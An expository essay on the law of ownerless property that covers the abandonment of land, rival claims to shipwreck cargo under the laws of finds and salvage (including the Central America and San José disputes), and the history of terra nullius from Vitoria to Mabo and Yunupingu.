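Many modern legal systems give ownerless things to the state before a private taker can acquire them. Scots law has a maxim that what belongs to nobody becomes the king's. It applies to things that once had an owner, so an abandoned chair belongs to the Crown, not to the person who picks it up. Wild animals, which may never have had an owner, still go to the captor.

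French law gives land without an owner to the commune (municipality) where it lies, or to the state if the commune does not want it. It also gives the state the estates of people who die without heirs. Discarded movable things mostly still go to whoever takes them first.

| Country | A discarded movable thing | Land without an owner | Treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The first taker | The regional state alone has the right to take it | Half to the finder and half to the landowner, except many archaeological finds |
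| France | The first taker | The commune or the state | Half to the finder and half to the landowner, except many archaeological finds |
| Scotland | The Crown | The Crown | The Crown |
| England | Usually the first taker | The Crown | The Crown, with a reward for the finder and landowner if a museum acquires it |

Res nullius on land now consists mainly of wild animals and things that people throw away. Wild animals were unowned in Justinian's time, but in Italy they belong to the state under a law of 1992. Where they are still unowned, hunting rights, closed seasons and conservation laws restrict who may capture them and when.

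These rules do not all have the same purpose. The Crown's claim to a Scottish treasure keeps a rare object for the public. But the state does not always want the property it receives. A French commune that receives a ruined farmhouse, for example, may mostly be taking on the cost of repairs.

### May an owner simply walk away?

In most common-law systems an owner may abandon a chair but not a piece of land. In feudal England somebody always had to hold the land and owe services for it, and today somebody has to pay the taxes and answer for the hazards. An owner can still lose land without consenting, for instance when a squatter occupies it for long enough, but it passes directly to a new owner.

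The rule can leave people with land they cannot get rid of. In *Pocono Springs Civic Association v. MacKenzie* (1995), a couple in Pennsylvania owned a plot that was unfit for a sewage system and could not find a buyer. They offered it to the local residents' association, which refused it. They stopped paying the taxes, and the authorities put the plot up for sale, but nobody bought it. Finally they wrote to everyone concerned to say they were abandoning it. The court held that they could not abandon the plot while they had good title, and made them pay the association's fees.

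The American law professor Lior Strahilevitz, in *The Right to Abandon* (2010), argues that a flat ban on abandoning land is a mistake. If land is worth something, an owner who abandons it need not find a buyer, and someone else gains. Strahilevitz accepts that people may not know whether an abandoned thing is free to take, that they may fight over it, and that it may decay before anyone claims it. He would therefore judge an abandonment by whether the property has a positive value and whether the owner has let possible takers know about it. He also finds it odd that people are often freer under the law to destroy their property than to abandon it.

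Eduardo Peñalver, in *The Illusory Right to Abandon* (2010), doubts that owners are as free to abandon even movable things as lawyers suppose. If all land has an owner, a person who wants to get rid of a sofa, for example, must leave it on his own land, where he remains responsible for it, or on someone else's, where he needs permission. Leaving it in the street is littering. Peñalver takes this as a sign that ownership carries obligations that an owner cannot drop whenever he likes.

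The two arguments conflict less than their titles suggest. Strahilevitz's is strongest for things somebody else would want, and Peñalver's for things nobody wants. The Pennsylvania plot shows how hard it can be to write a rule for both kinds of thing. Its owners wanted to abandon it because nobody would take it, and letting them do so would have moved the fees to their neighbours.

Civil-law countries are also divided on whether owners may renounce land. Angelosanto (2025), in *The renunciation of real estate ownership beyond "subjective rights" and "legal persons"*, describes an extensive recent debate on the question and looks to Roman law for guidance. The Italian Civil Code gives ownerless land to the state, so an owner who renounced a crumbling hillside would pass the burden of it to the public.

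German law allows an owner to give up land by a declaration to the land registry, which addresses the concern about notice. The regional state may then take the land, and if it waives its right, a private person can acquire the plot through the registry. The courts do not let a co-owner of land abandon only his share, because the others would have to pay his part of the costs. The Roman jurist Modestinus saw no difficulty in this kind of abandonment. A person who gives up contaminated land still has a duty to clean it.

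## Who may keep what is found in a shipwreck?

In Plautus's *Rudens*, a slave and fisherman called Gripus claims a trunk from a shipwreck because he caught it in the common sea. In the lines that Dursi quotes in *Common (and Collective) Property*, he says that he sells his fish openly in the market and nobody asks for a share. Trachalio, another slave, who has grabbed the rope of the net, answers that if the trunk came out of the common sea, he should have part of it. Gripus replies that fishermen would starve under such a rule, because every shopper would claim a share of the fish.

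Both men argue from where the trunk was, which does not show whether it has an owner. It belongs to Labrax, a pimp who has survived the shipwreck and wants it back. He recovers it only after swearing to pay Gripus a talent of silver. When Labrax tries to break his oath, Gripus's master holds him to it, and Gripus gets his freedom as part of the bargain. The owner keeps his property and the finder gets a reward, which is roughly what maritime courts now aim for.

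Roman owners also kept their title to cargo that a crew threw overboard to save a ship. Julian compared such an owner to a man who puts down a heavy load on the road, meaning to come back for it with help. Under a rule that the Romans took from Rhodes, everyone whose property the jettison had saved had to share the loss. For a year after a wreck, its victims could sue looters for four times the value of the goods they took.

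### Finds and salvage

Modern admiralty courts, which hear maritime cases, choose between two bodies of law when someone recovers property from a wreck. The law of finds gives the finder ownership of an abandoned wreck or cargo. The law of salvage leaves ownership unchanged and gives the rescuer a reward. *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Atlantic Mutual Insurance Company* (1992), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, compares the two at length.

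| | Law of finds | Law of salvage |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the property at the start? | Nobody | The original owner or a successor |
| What must the claimant intend? | To become the owner | To save the property |
| What must the claimant do? | Take firm control of it | Save it from danger without already being bound to do so |
| What does success bring? | Ownership | A reward, which may exceed the value of the work |
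| What can someone who only helped expect? | Nothing | Possibly a share of the reward |

The law of finds is occupatio applied to wrecks. Courts traditionally used it for things that had never had an owner, such as fish, whales and ambergris, and only recently extended it to long-lost ships. Salvage is much more ordinary. When a river crew rescued 23 drifting barges, for example, a trial court awarded the rescuers 20 per cent of the barges' value, or $3,761,500, according to the Fifth Circuit, which heard the owner's appeal.

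Admiralty courts presume that salvage law applies. Their first reason is that losing a ship in a storm is no evidence that the owner wanted to give it up. The second is an argument by Judge Abraham Sofaer, which the Fourth Circuit adopted, that the law of finds encourages people to work secretly and hide what they recover, because an earlier owner or a rival finder could leave them with nothing. A salvor can expect payment even if the owner appears, and so has less to fear from working openly.

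To overcome the presumption, a claimant must prove abandonment by clear and convincing evidence, such as an owner's declaration. The passage of time is not enough, but a court may infer abandonment if the wreck is ancient and no owner comes forward. In a case about Spanish treasure ships that sank off Florida in 1622, another appeals court thought that treating the owner as still existing "stretches a fiction to absurd lengths". But Spain had not claimed those ships, and everyone in the case agreed that the original owners had abandoned them.

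### The gold of the *Central America*

The steamship *Central America* sank in a hurricane on 12 September 1857, about 160 miles off South Carolina. About 425 people died. The ship was carrying $1,219,189 in commercial gold, as well as whatever the passengers were bringing home from the Californian goldfields. American and British insurers paid the shippers' claims and so became the owners of the commercial gold. In 1858 two of the insurers hired an inventor, Brutus de Villeroi, to raise it with his "Submarine boat" for 75 per cent of the treasure. Nobody knew that the gold lay 8,000 feet down, and nothing came of the plan.

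The Columbus-America Discovery Group, an Ohio company, located the wreck in 1988 and began to bring up gold with a robot. It asked a federal court to declare it the owner. The insurers opposed the claim, as did rival searchers who said the company had used their sonar survey. The trial judge gave Columbus-America everything. He reasoned that the insurers had abandoned the gold by doing nothing about it since 1858 and deliberately destroying their papers.

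The Fourth Circuit reversed this decision by two votes to one. It found no evidence that anyone had destroyed the papers on purpose. After 134 years they were at least as likely to have been lost, and a would-be salvor had stolen one insurer's entire file. The insurers had also behaved like owners. Once deep-sea recovery became practical in the 1970s, they discussed contracts with several salvors and never gave up their rights. Columbus-America itself had written to many of them to ask whether they would part with any claims to nineteenth-century wrecks, without saying which wreck it had in mind.

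Judge Widener, who dissented, thought the majority had in effect required an owner to say that it was abandoning its property. He also objected that abandonment was a question of fact, on which an appeals court should defer to the judge who had heard the witnesses. That is a serious objection to how the majority reached its result, but the majority had the stronger argument about the insurers' silence. Nobody could have reached the gold for more than a century, so the insurers' failure to try is weak evidence that they no longer wanted it.

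The decision covered only the insured gold. No successor of the shipping company claimed the vessel, and no passenger's descendant claimed the gold in the carpetbags and trunks, so the court allowed Columbus-America to become the owner of both as finder. Gold from the same wreck could therefore come under different laws, depending on whether anyone had claimed it in court.

The trial court then had to set a reward for the insured gold. American courts consider the salvors' labour, skill and promptness, the value of the equipment they put at risk, the danger they faced, the value of what they saved and the danger it was in. The Fourth Circuit added how well they had protected the historical and archaeological value of the wreck. Columbus-America received 90 per cent. Judge Hall (1995), writing for the same court, upheld the award and rejected the rival searchers' claim. He also ruled that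 each insurer had to prove which part of the gold it had insured before it could take a share of the other 10 per cent.

As a salvor, the company was awarded 90 per cent of the treasure, whereas an owner would have kept all of it. The remaining 10 per cent could have been worth up to $100 million, since the court had heard that the whole treasure might fetch up to $1 billion. Because the company was a salvor, the court also kept control over how it sold the gold and divided the proceeds.

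### The *Titanic* and the *Mercedes*

The litigation over the *Titanic* raised the question of whether a salvor can later claim ownership of a wreck as a finder. In 1994 a federal court in Virginia gave RMS Titanic, Inc. the exclusive right to salvage the wreck. The Fourth Circuit held in 1999 that this right did not allow the company to stop other people from visiting and photographing the wreck. Salvage law protects the work of rescuing property, and viewing or photographing a wreck does not by itself interfere with that work.

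In 2004 the company claimed ownership, under the law of finds, of objects it had already raised as a salvor. The trial court refused, and the Fourth Circuit agreed in 2006. A salvor looks after property on behalf of its owner and under the court's supervision. If it could later switch to the law of finds, it would profit from defeating the claim of the owner whose property it was supposed to protect.

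The company did better under salvage law. In 2010 the trial court valued the objects at about $110 million and set the reward at their full value. In 2011 it gave the company title to the objects instead of money. Unlike an ordinary finder, who could have auctioned the objects one by one, the company had to keep the collection together, conserve it and make it available to the public.

Odyssey Marine Exploration, a Florida company, raised about 594,000 coins from an Atlantic wreck in 2007 but kept none of them. The wreck was the *Nuestra Señora de las Mercedes*, a Spanish frigate that blew up in a battle with British warships in 1804. Spain claimed the coins, as did Peru and descendants of the merchants who had shipped some of them. Odyssey argued that the frigate had been on a commercial voyage and that most of the coins had been private property.

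The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled in 2011 that the *Mercedes* was a Spanish warship and that American courts could not take it or its cargo into custody. This meant they had no power to hear the rival claims, so Odyssey got neither ownership nor a reward. The court did not decide whether Spain owned every coin. Odyssey handed the coins over, and Spain flew them home in February 2012.

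### Wrecks that neither law reaches

The *Mercedes* ruling rested on sovereign immunity, the rule that one state's courts may not seize another state's public property except in limited cases. The United States, Spain and several other naval powers go further for warships, holding that a state owns its sunken vessel until it expressly gives up ownership. On that view, the state still owns the wreck after two centuries of silence, and a salvor needs its permission before touching it. This protects war graves and military secrets, but it also lets a government claim a ship it has ignored for generations once a company has paid to find it.

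A country can take wrecks in its own waters away from finders. Under the US Abandoned Shipwreck Act of 1987, the federal government claims abandoned wrecks that are embedded in an American state's submerged lands, as well as certain historic wrecks lying there, and transfers most of them to that state. Neither the law of finds nor the law of salvage applies to these wrecks. The submerged lands usually extend three nautical miles from the coast, so the Act would not have covered the *Central America*. The Act also applies only to abandoned ships. Virginia claimed two Spanish warships under it and authorised a company to salvage them, but the Fourth Circuit held in 2000 that Spain had never abandoned them.

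The International Convention on Salvage of 1989 is mainly meant to encourage the rescue of ships and cargoes, and it sets out how to calculate the salvor's reward. It generally does not apply to warships, and a salvor who ignores an owner's reasonable refusal of help receives no payment. A state that joins may choose not to apply the convention to historic property on the seabed. The convention has no rule on who becomes the owner of an abandoned wreck.

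The UNESCO Convention on the Protection of the Underwater Cultural Heritage, adopted in 2001, covers traces of human life that have been under water for at least 100 years. Parties must consider leaving a site as it is before they allow any other activity, and they may not let anyone exploit it commercially. The laws of finds and salvage apply only if the competent authorities approve the work, the work complies with the convention, and anything recovered gets the greatest possible protection. The convention binds only the states that have joined, which do not include the United States.

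### Who owns the *San José*?

The Spanish galleon *San José* was carrying gold, silver and emeralds when it sank off Cartagena in 1708 after a battle with the British navy. Almost 600 people died. Estimates of the cargo's current value range from $4 billion to $20 billion, according to Lopez (2026), in *A gripping account of the hunt for the treasure-laden San José shipwreck*.

The American company Sea Search-Armada states in *Claimant's Amended Statement of Claim* (2024) that its predecessors discovered the wreck of the San José. Colombia, which announced its own discovery in 2015, denies this in its *Statement of Defense* (2024). The company wants $10 billion, which it says is half the value of the cargo. According to NZDRC's *The treasure of the San José*, it bases its claim to half on an agreement with Colombia.

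The law of finds would not help the company. Even if its predecessors did locate the ship in the early 1980s, they never had control of it, and Spain now claims to own it. The law of salvage would not help either, because the company has not saved anything. Its claim depends on what Colombia promised, so it has sued as a foreign investor under the trade agreement between Colombia and the United States, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Respondent's Preliminary Objections* (2024) records. The arbitrators can order Colombia to pay compensation without deciding who owns the galleon.

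Colombia replies that the cargo is national heritage and therefore not "treasure" that anyone can divide. Its Supreme Court drew this distinction in 2007, when it recognised a right to half of any treasure at the site the company had reported, but excluded objects that belonged to the national heritage. If the whole cargo is heritage, that right covers none of it.

Spain has the best claim under the rule about warships. It asked to join the arbitration on the ground that the *San José* was a ship of its navy, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decisión sobre la solicitud de España para intervenir* (2023). The ship had 62 guns and sank in battle, so it is hard to class as an ordinary merchant ship. Colombia points out that the wreck lies in its waters. Sovereignty over those waters allows Colombia to control who goes there and to apply its own heritage law, but does not by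 itself make it the owner of the wreck. The UNESCO convention does not settle the matter between them, because Spain is a party but Colombia abstained from the vote that adopted it and had not joined when the arbitration began.

Peru argues that the gold was plundered from its land. Indigenous groups in South America say it belongs to them because colonial masters exploited their ancestors to extract it. The laws of finds and salvage give these claimants very little help, because both depend on who owned the cargo when the ship sank and whether that owner later abandoned it. A claim that the owner never had a right to the gold must rest on some other law.

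In May 2026 the arbitration was still officially pending, according to an archaeologist quoted in *Controversy resurfaces in Colombia over treasure-filled San José shipwreck* (Ontiveros Valdés, 2026). Five months later the wreck was still 600 metres down, and Spain and Colombia were still disputing the title to it (*San José, el galeón del tesoro que aún disputan España y Colombia*, Qué!, 2026). In November 2025 Colombia's researchers used underwater robots to raise a cannon, a porcelain cup and three coins.

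### Salvors and archaeologists

Commercial salvors argue that without them nobody would find most deep wrecks. In the search for the *Central America*, Hall recounts, Columbus-America raised money from private investors and hired a specialist to divide nearly 1,500 square miles of ocean into small squares, each with an estimated probability of containing the ship. The sonar picked up the wreck near the edge of the map, in a square with a probability of less than one in a thousand. The company then spent the summer of 1987 exploring the wrong ship, more than thirty miles away. Investors would hardly have paid for this without the prospect of profit. Salvors add that wrecks decay and trawlers damage them, so a wreck left alone may slowly be lost.

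Archaeologists object that salvors are paid for recovering valuables rather than for preserving evidence. Gold sells for a high price wherever it lay in the ship, but a historian may learn more from which objects lay together, and a hurried recovery permanently destroys that evidence. Lopez quotes the writer Julian Sancton, who reports that only three of the many galleons believed lost in the Caribbean had ever been found and identified, and that treasure hunters had ransacked all three before anyone could study them properly. Rodrigo Pacheco Ruiz, a deep-sea archaeologist, also rejects the argument that decay justifies salvaging the *San José*. He told Ontiveros Valdés that sites like it are not at risk and that "human intervention" destroys them.

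Salvage law rewards people for rescuing property from danger, but if a wreck has been stable for three centuries, salvage may be the main danger to it. Whether a particular wreck is stable depends on the facts, and the answer may differ between a wooden hull in shallow water and gold at 8,000 feet.

Keeping companies out does not guarantee good archaeology either. A Colombian watchdog group alleges that people looted or interfered with the *San José* in 2016 and 2022, while the state was in charge of it. The government's heritage institute denies any looting. Pacheco compared images from 2015 and 2016 and found that sediment had disappeared from particular areas, but said the cause could be natural. Critics also complained that the government gave no scientific reason for raising the cannon, the cup and the coins. Ricardo Borrero, a member of the research team who had earlier opposed a full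 excavation, replied that the objects help show how well the site is preserved.

The Fourth Circuit tried to encourage careful salvage by rewarding it. That helps, but the reward still comes out of the cargo, which gives salvors little reason to work on a wreck full of pottery. A state could instead pay a company a fixed fee for locating a wreck and let archaeologists decide whether to raise anything. The company would have to trust the state to pay. Maritime Archaeology Consultants, the Swiss firm that helped Colombia find the *San José* in 2015, is now seeking compensation because Colombia declared the galleon a cultural site in 2020 and barred private involvement.

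## Can land with people living on it count as unowned?

The Roman rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first covered wild animals, gems on a beach and islands that rose out of the sea. From the sixteenth century, European lawyers applied it to whole countries. It was fairly easy to apply to an uninhabited island, but anyone applying it to an inhabited country had to explain why the people living there did not already own or rule it.

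The step from animals to land was an old one. Cicero wrote that nothing is private by nature, and that some land became private long ago when people moved into vacant places. Grotius thought the Batavi, a Germanic people, had become masters of Holland in this way, because it was empty when they arrived. Benton and Straumann quote both passages in *Acquiring Empire by Law* (2010), their account of how early modern empires used Roman law.

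States borrowed the Roman rule of occupation but used it to claim the authority to make law in a territory, whereas a Roman who caught a boar only became its owner under existing law. The test of possession stayed much the same. In the 1933 Eastern Greenland case, Norway argued that the area had no sovereign and was open to occupation. The Permanent Court of International Justice asked whether Denmark had shown an intention to act as sovereign and had actually exercised some authority, which is close to the Roman jurist Paul's requirement of "body and mind". The court ruled for Denmark, requiring little evidence of control because the territory was so cold and thinly populated.

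### Vitoria: the Americas already had owners

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, lectured in 1539 on Spain's right to rule the Americas. He began by arguing that the inhabitants had been true owners, both publicly and privately, before the Spaniards came. Some of his contemporaries denied this on the grounds that the inhabitants were sinners, unbelievers or incapable of reason. Vitoria replied that neither sin nor unbelief ends ownership, and that people with cities, marriages, magistrates, laws and trade plainly had the use of reason.

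This refuted the argument from discovery. The law of nations gives ownerless things to the first taker, but these lands had owners. Discovery therefore gave Spain no more right to the Americas than the Americans would have had to Spain if they had discovered it first. Fitzmaurice and other historians disagree about whether Vitoria was defending the inhabitants' property or their sovereignty. Benton and Straumann think he was defending both, which fits his phrase "publicly and privately".

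Vitoria did apply the first-taker rule to some things in the Americas. He thought that the Spaniards had a right to travel and trade there, and that gold in common ground or pearls in the sea belonged to whoever took them first, as fish did. If the inhabitants kept the Spaniards out by force and would not listen to reason, he thought Spain could defend these rights by war, and in the end by conquest. His argument therefore allowed Spain to gain an empire, but not by discovery alone. Domingo de Soto, another Salamanca theologian, said he did not know by what right Spain held its overseas empire.

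### Vattel: hunters hold too much land

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel reached a different conclusion in *The Law of Nations* (1758) by adding a duty to cultivate land. He argued that peoples who lived by hunting or herding took up far more land than they would need if they farmed it, so they could not complain if more crowded nations settled on part of it. He thought the peoples of North America roamed over their land rather than living on it, and so did not truly possess it.

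Vattel set limits that later users of the argument tended to drop. He called Spain's conquest of Mexico and Peru a usurpation, because those countries had civilised governments. In North America he allowed settlers to take only land that the inhabitants did not particularly need, and he praised the New England Puritans and William Penn for buying theirs. These views do not easily support a right to take a whole continent without paying.

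The claim that the inhabitants did not farm was often wrong, since many of the peoples of eastern North America grew maize. Europeans also applied the principle selectively. No European government let landless farmers take over a nobleman's deer park on the ground that he used it only for hunting.

### A right to stay, but not to sell

In 1773 and 1775, chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations sold land north-west of the Ohio River to private buyers. People who claimed the land through those sales later sued William M'Intosh, whose title came from the United States. M'Intosh used John Locke's theory that labour creates property to argue that the tribes had never owned land they could sell, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*.

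Chief Justice Marshall, in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), ruled for M'Intosh on a different ground. He wrote that the European powers had agreed among themselves that discovery gave the discoverer's government a title against all other Europeans, including the sole right to acquire the land from its inhabitants. The inhabitants remained its "rightful occupants" and could keep and use it as they chose, but they could not transfer full title to anyone except that government or its successor. In Hohfeld's terms, they had a liberty to use the land and a right that others stay off it, but no power to sell it on the open market. A private buyer could get at most a title under the tribe's own laws, which American courts would not enforce against the United States.

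Marshall did not treat the land as terra nullius. He discussed the discovery of an uninhabited country separately, and he accepted that these tribes had been in rightful possession. But the government, the only buyer they were allowed, could end their right by purchase or conquest, so they had very little protection against it.

Marshall wrote that "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny", and he declined to decide whether farmers have a right to expel hunters. He called it an extravagant pretension to turn the discovery of an inhabited country into a conquest, but said the courts could not question it because most property in the United States now depended on it. This explains why an American judge felt unable to rule otherwise, but not why the tribes should have lost the power to sell. For that, Marshall offered only "some excuse, if not justification", in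 the habits of people he called "fierce savages". He was relying on much the same argument about hunters that he had declined to decide.

### New South Wales as a "settled" colony

James Cook sailed in 1768 with instructions to take possession of suitable places with the consent of the natives, or in the king's name if he found the country uninhabited. In 1770 he claimed the east coast of Australia without anyone's consent, although he had met people along it. Joseph Banks, the naturalist on the voyage, guessed that the interior was empty. He told a House of Commons committee in 1785 that there was no prospect of buying land there, because the people wanted nothing the visitors had except food. Britain founded its colony three years later without a treaty or purchase.

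In English law, whether a colony's inhabitants kept their own laws depended on how the Crown had acquired the colony. William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the standard account of English law, drew this distinction in passages quoted in the High Court of Australia's *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992). If English subjects settled an uninhabited country, English law applied there at once. If the king conquered a country or received it by treaty, its own laws generally stayed in force until he changed them. New South Wales counted as settled, so the courts assumed it had no earlier law to preserve.

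Blackstone's wording made it easier to mistake inhabited land for unowned land. He described settled colonies as lands the English had found "desert and uncultivated", and a few lines later as "uninhabited". A country of hunters could fit the first description, as Europeans understood cultivation, but not the second. Blackstone had misgivings about seizing "countries already peopled" and driving out or massacring the inhabitants.

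In 1835 the grazier John Batman made an agreement with leaders of the Kulin people for about 600,000 acres around what is now Melbourne. Governor Richard Bourke declared such bargains void against the Crown and called people who relied on them trespassers on the "vacant lands of the Crown". Marshall had also held that private buyers got no title from the inhabitants, but he recognised the sellers as rightful occupants, whereas Bourke called the land vacant. In *Attorney-General v Brown* (1847), the chief justice of New South Wales, Alfred Stephen, reasoned that the Crown owned the colony's waste land because there was "no other proprietor".

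The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for the colonies, gave this view its highest authority in *Cooper v Stuart* (1889). The government wanted ten acres in Sydney for a public park and relied on a condition in an 1823 land grant. To decide whether an English property rule had made the condition void, Lord Watson had to say how English law had reached the colony. He said New South Wales had been "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law" when Britain annexed it. No Aboriginal person was a party to the case, and neither side had any reason to dispute the description.

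### Where the words came from

None of these judges or officials used the expression "terra nullius". A similar one, *territorium nullius*, became common among international lawyers during the partition of Africa in the 1880s. In a report for the Institute of International Law, a learned society, the German jurist Ferdinand von Martitz proposed to define it as any region not effectively under the sovereignty or protection of a state in the community of international law, whether or not people lived there. On that definition, an African kingdom with courts and taxes could be *territorium nullius*. The Institute left the definition out of its 1888 declaration on occupation.

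"Terra nullius" came into use mainly through disputes about the polar regions, where some of the land was uninhabited. In 1909 the lawyer Camille Piccioni applied it to Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago that had no native population and no sovereign. Companies from several countries were mining coal there, but there was no government to register their claims or settle boundary disputes.

Norway, Russia and Sweden drafted a convention in 1912 under which Spitsbergen would "remain" terra nullius. They meant that no state could annex it and that people of all nations could use it, which made it more like a res communis than a res nullius. The First World War ended the plan. A treaty of 1920 gave Norway sovereignty but also gave the nationals of all the parties equal rights to hunt, fish and mine there, and set up a procedure for recognising miners' existing claims.

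The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Western Sahara had been terra nullius when Spain colonised it in 1884. In its *Western Sahara* opinion of 1975, the court unanimously found that it had not. The region's nomads were socially and politically organised, with chiefs who could represent them, and states at the time did not treat land inhabited by such peoples as terra nullius. Spain itself had claimed to rely on agreements with local chiefs. The court also found that some of the tribes had ties with Morocco or with what became Mauritania, but that neither country had been sovereign there. The people of the territory were therefore still entitled to decide its future, but Morocco moved in later that year.

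Paul Coe, a Wiradjuri activist, then brought the term into Australian litigation. He argued that Britain had wrongly treated Australia as terra nullius when it was the territory of a sovereign Aboriginal nation. In 1979 the High Court of Australia refused to let his case go ahead.

### *Mabo* and the difference between ruling and owning

In 1982 Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people sued Queensland over the Murray Islands, which lie between Australia and New Guinea. Queensland had annexed the islands in 1879. The Meriam people were keen gardeners who used landmarks such as particular trees to mark the boundaries between plots. In 1882 a visiting official, Captain Pennefather, reported that small properties passed from father to son and that the people "absolutely refuse to sell their land at any price". Another official thought that every valuable tree had a hereditary owner.

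Queensland argued that the Crown came to own all the land in the islands when it became sovereign over them. The High Court rejected this six to one. Justice Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, agreed that the Crown had acquired sovereignty and with it a "radical title", the underlying power to grant land or take it for public use. But this made the Crown the full owner only if the land had no other owner, and the Meriam people owned it under their own customs. Earlier cases had assumed that such people did not count as owners. Brennan thought that international law had "enlarged" terra nullius to cover inhabited countries, and that Australian judges could no longer base land law on such an unjust assumption.

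The court therefore recognised "native title", the rights to land that Indigenous people hold under their own laws and customs. This made claims possible on the mainland as well. But the judges did not question Britain's acquisition of sovereignty, because a country's own courts cannot review it. The article *No decorous veil* calls this a paradox, since the court in *Mabo* condemned the enlarged notion of terra nullius as a basis for property while sovereignty still rested on it. The court also held that the Crown had ended native title wherever it had validly granted the land to someone else on inconsistent terms, such as freehold. A majority held that losing native title in this way did not in itself entitle the former holders to damages at common law.

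Brennan explained these limits by saying that the court could change an unjust rule, but not if the change would "fracture the skeleton of principle" that held the law together. Marshall had reasoned similarly in 1823, but Brennan asked how much of the old rule the court could discard without damaging the legal system, and concluded that it could discard the part about ownership.

### Did anyone actually believe in terra nullius?

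The historian Henry Reynolds argued in *The Law of the Land* (1987) that terra nullius conflated two claims, that Aboriginal people had no sovereign and that they owned no land. He thought the second was indefensible even at the time. Philip Gidley King, an early governor of New South Wales, told his successor that he had always considered Aboriginal people "the real Proprietors of the Soil". The document that established South Australia in 1836 expressly preserved their right to land they actually occupied, though the colonists largely ignored that right. The *Mabo* judges also treated terra nullius as the theory behind the dispossession. The Australian Dictionary of Biography describes it as a doctrine that had been central to Australian law since 1788.

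David Ritter, a lawyer, pointed out in 1996 that earlier Australian courts had not used the term *terra nullius* when they denied Aboriginal land rights, so *Mabo* had rejected a doctrine that was never formally part of the law. In *The Invention of Terra Nullius* (2005), Michael Connor went further and accused historians of adopting the idea for political reasons. Fitzmaurice (2014), in *Beyond "terra nullius"*, agrees that the term is late. He thinks historians and courts took it up in the 1980s and 1990s to describe, and to oppose, a much older view that non-European peoples had no property or no sovereignty.

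Ritter and Connor are right about the word, but that does not excuse the people who took the land. A man who pockets a wallet because he assumes that anything left on a bench is free to take is relying on the first-taker rule, even if he has never heard of it. Stephen's "no other proprietor" and Bourke's "vacant lands" show the same assumption in plain English. Benton and Straumann similarly criticise Connor for defining terra nullius as land without a sovereign, a meaning that arose only in the late nineteenth century. Earlier officials, they say, could have reasoned by analogy from the Roman idea of things without an owner. They think Europeans borrowed Roman reasoning loosely, often without citing it. This is probably the best account of what happened, but it is hard to test, because almost any claim to land looks a little like occupatio if the borrowing can be loose enough.

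Fitzmaurice's research also removes the excuse that nobody at the time knew better. He shows that Europeans often discussed occupation in order to deny that they had a right to colonise, as Vitoria did more than two centuries before Cook sailed. It is much less clear that such critics affected what settlers did.

Reynolds's account suggests that British officials had good reason to know they were taking other people's property, which leaves the government without an excuse. But it can make the remedy look too easy, as if a court could repair the damage by overruling a single false doctrine. *Mabo* overruled the doctrine, but most of the land stayed with those who held it at the time of the ruling.

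### What officials failed to recognise

Many of these rulings and arguments rested on the same mistake. When Europeans found no ploughed fields, fences, written titles or market in land, they concluded that nobody owned the land, even though its inhabitants could have held it in other ways.

In 1968 Yolngu clans went to court to stop a bauxite mine on the Gove Peninsula in northern Australia. Justice Blackburn listened to their evidence at length and found, in his 1971 judgment, that they had an elaborate legal system, "a government of laws, and not of men". He nevertheless held that their relationship to the land was not property, concluding that the clan seemed to belong to the land more than the land belonged to the clan. He thought property generally includes the rights to use a thing, to exclude others and to dispose of it, but the clans let others use their land freely and could not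 sell it.

Blackburn's test was demanding because it treated the typical features of ownership as requirements. As van der Vossen argues, a property right may lack almost any one of its usual parts. For centuries, English families held estates that the current owner could not sell away from his heirs, and nobody said that these estates were ownerless.

Failure to recognise an unfamiliar system of land ownership cannot be the whole explanation, however. The Meriam people had gardens, boundaries, inheritance and tenants, and officials reported this to their superiors in the 1880s. Yet a century later Queensland still argued that the land had become the Crown's on annexation. The Meriam people were owners by Vattel's standard, and Brennan doubted that the facts would ever have justified treating their islands as terra nullius.

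### Compensation for what the Crown took

The Yolngu lost their case in 1971, but it prompted an inquiry that led to a land rights statute for the Northern Territory in 1976, as LSJ's *Native title older and deeper than the constitution* recounts. Galarrwuy Yunupingu, who had interpreted for his elders in that case, later brought a new claim for the Gumatj clan. It sought compensation for mining leases and other interests in land on the Gove Peninsula that the Commonwealth, Australia's national government, had granted or taken for itself between 1939 and 1969.

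The Australian constitution allows the national parliament to acquire property only on "just terms". The Commonwealth accepted that native title was property, but argued that ending it took nothing away, because it had always been liable to end when the Crown granted the land to someone else.

In *Commonwealth of Australia v Yunupingu* (2025), the High Court of Australia rejected the argument that native title contains a condition for its own ending. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Commonwealth v Yunupingu* (2025), by lawyers who had acted for the losing side, sets out the reasoning of the four judges who wrote jointly. The judges distinguished a right with such a condition from an ordinary right that a government can override. A farmer whose land can be lawfully expropriated still fully owns it until then. The clan's own laws also did not make its title conditional on what the Crown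 might do. Finally, the judges reasoned that *Mabo* had rejected terra nullius because it denied Indigenous people the equal protection of the law, and that a specially weak form of title would "perpetuate its own form of injustice".

All seven judges agreed that the guarantee of just terms applied in the territories and covered native title. The ruling dealt with preliminary points of law, so it did not set an amount of compensation. It concerned the Commonwealth's own acts, and the constitution does not require the Australian states to provide just terms. Even so, Fellows and Mills, in *'Just terms', native title and the territories*, conclude that the ruling exposes the Commonwealth to significant liability for acts going back to the early 1900s.

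Courts are now working out how much such losses are worth. In May 2026 the Federal Court ordered the mining company Fortescue to pay the Yindjibarndi people of Western Australia A$150.3 million for four iron ore mines built without their corporation's permission. The court found that the mines had destroyed 124 culturally significant sites. The Yindjibarndi had asked for A$1.8 billion, and Fortescue had proposed a limit of A$8.1 million (Xinhua, *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue*, 2026). By late September the Yindjibarndi, the state government and Fortescue had all appealed (McNamara, *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling*, 2026).

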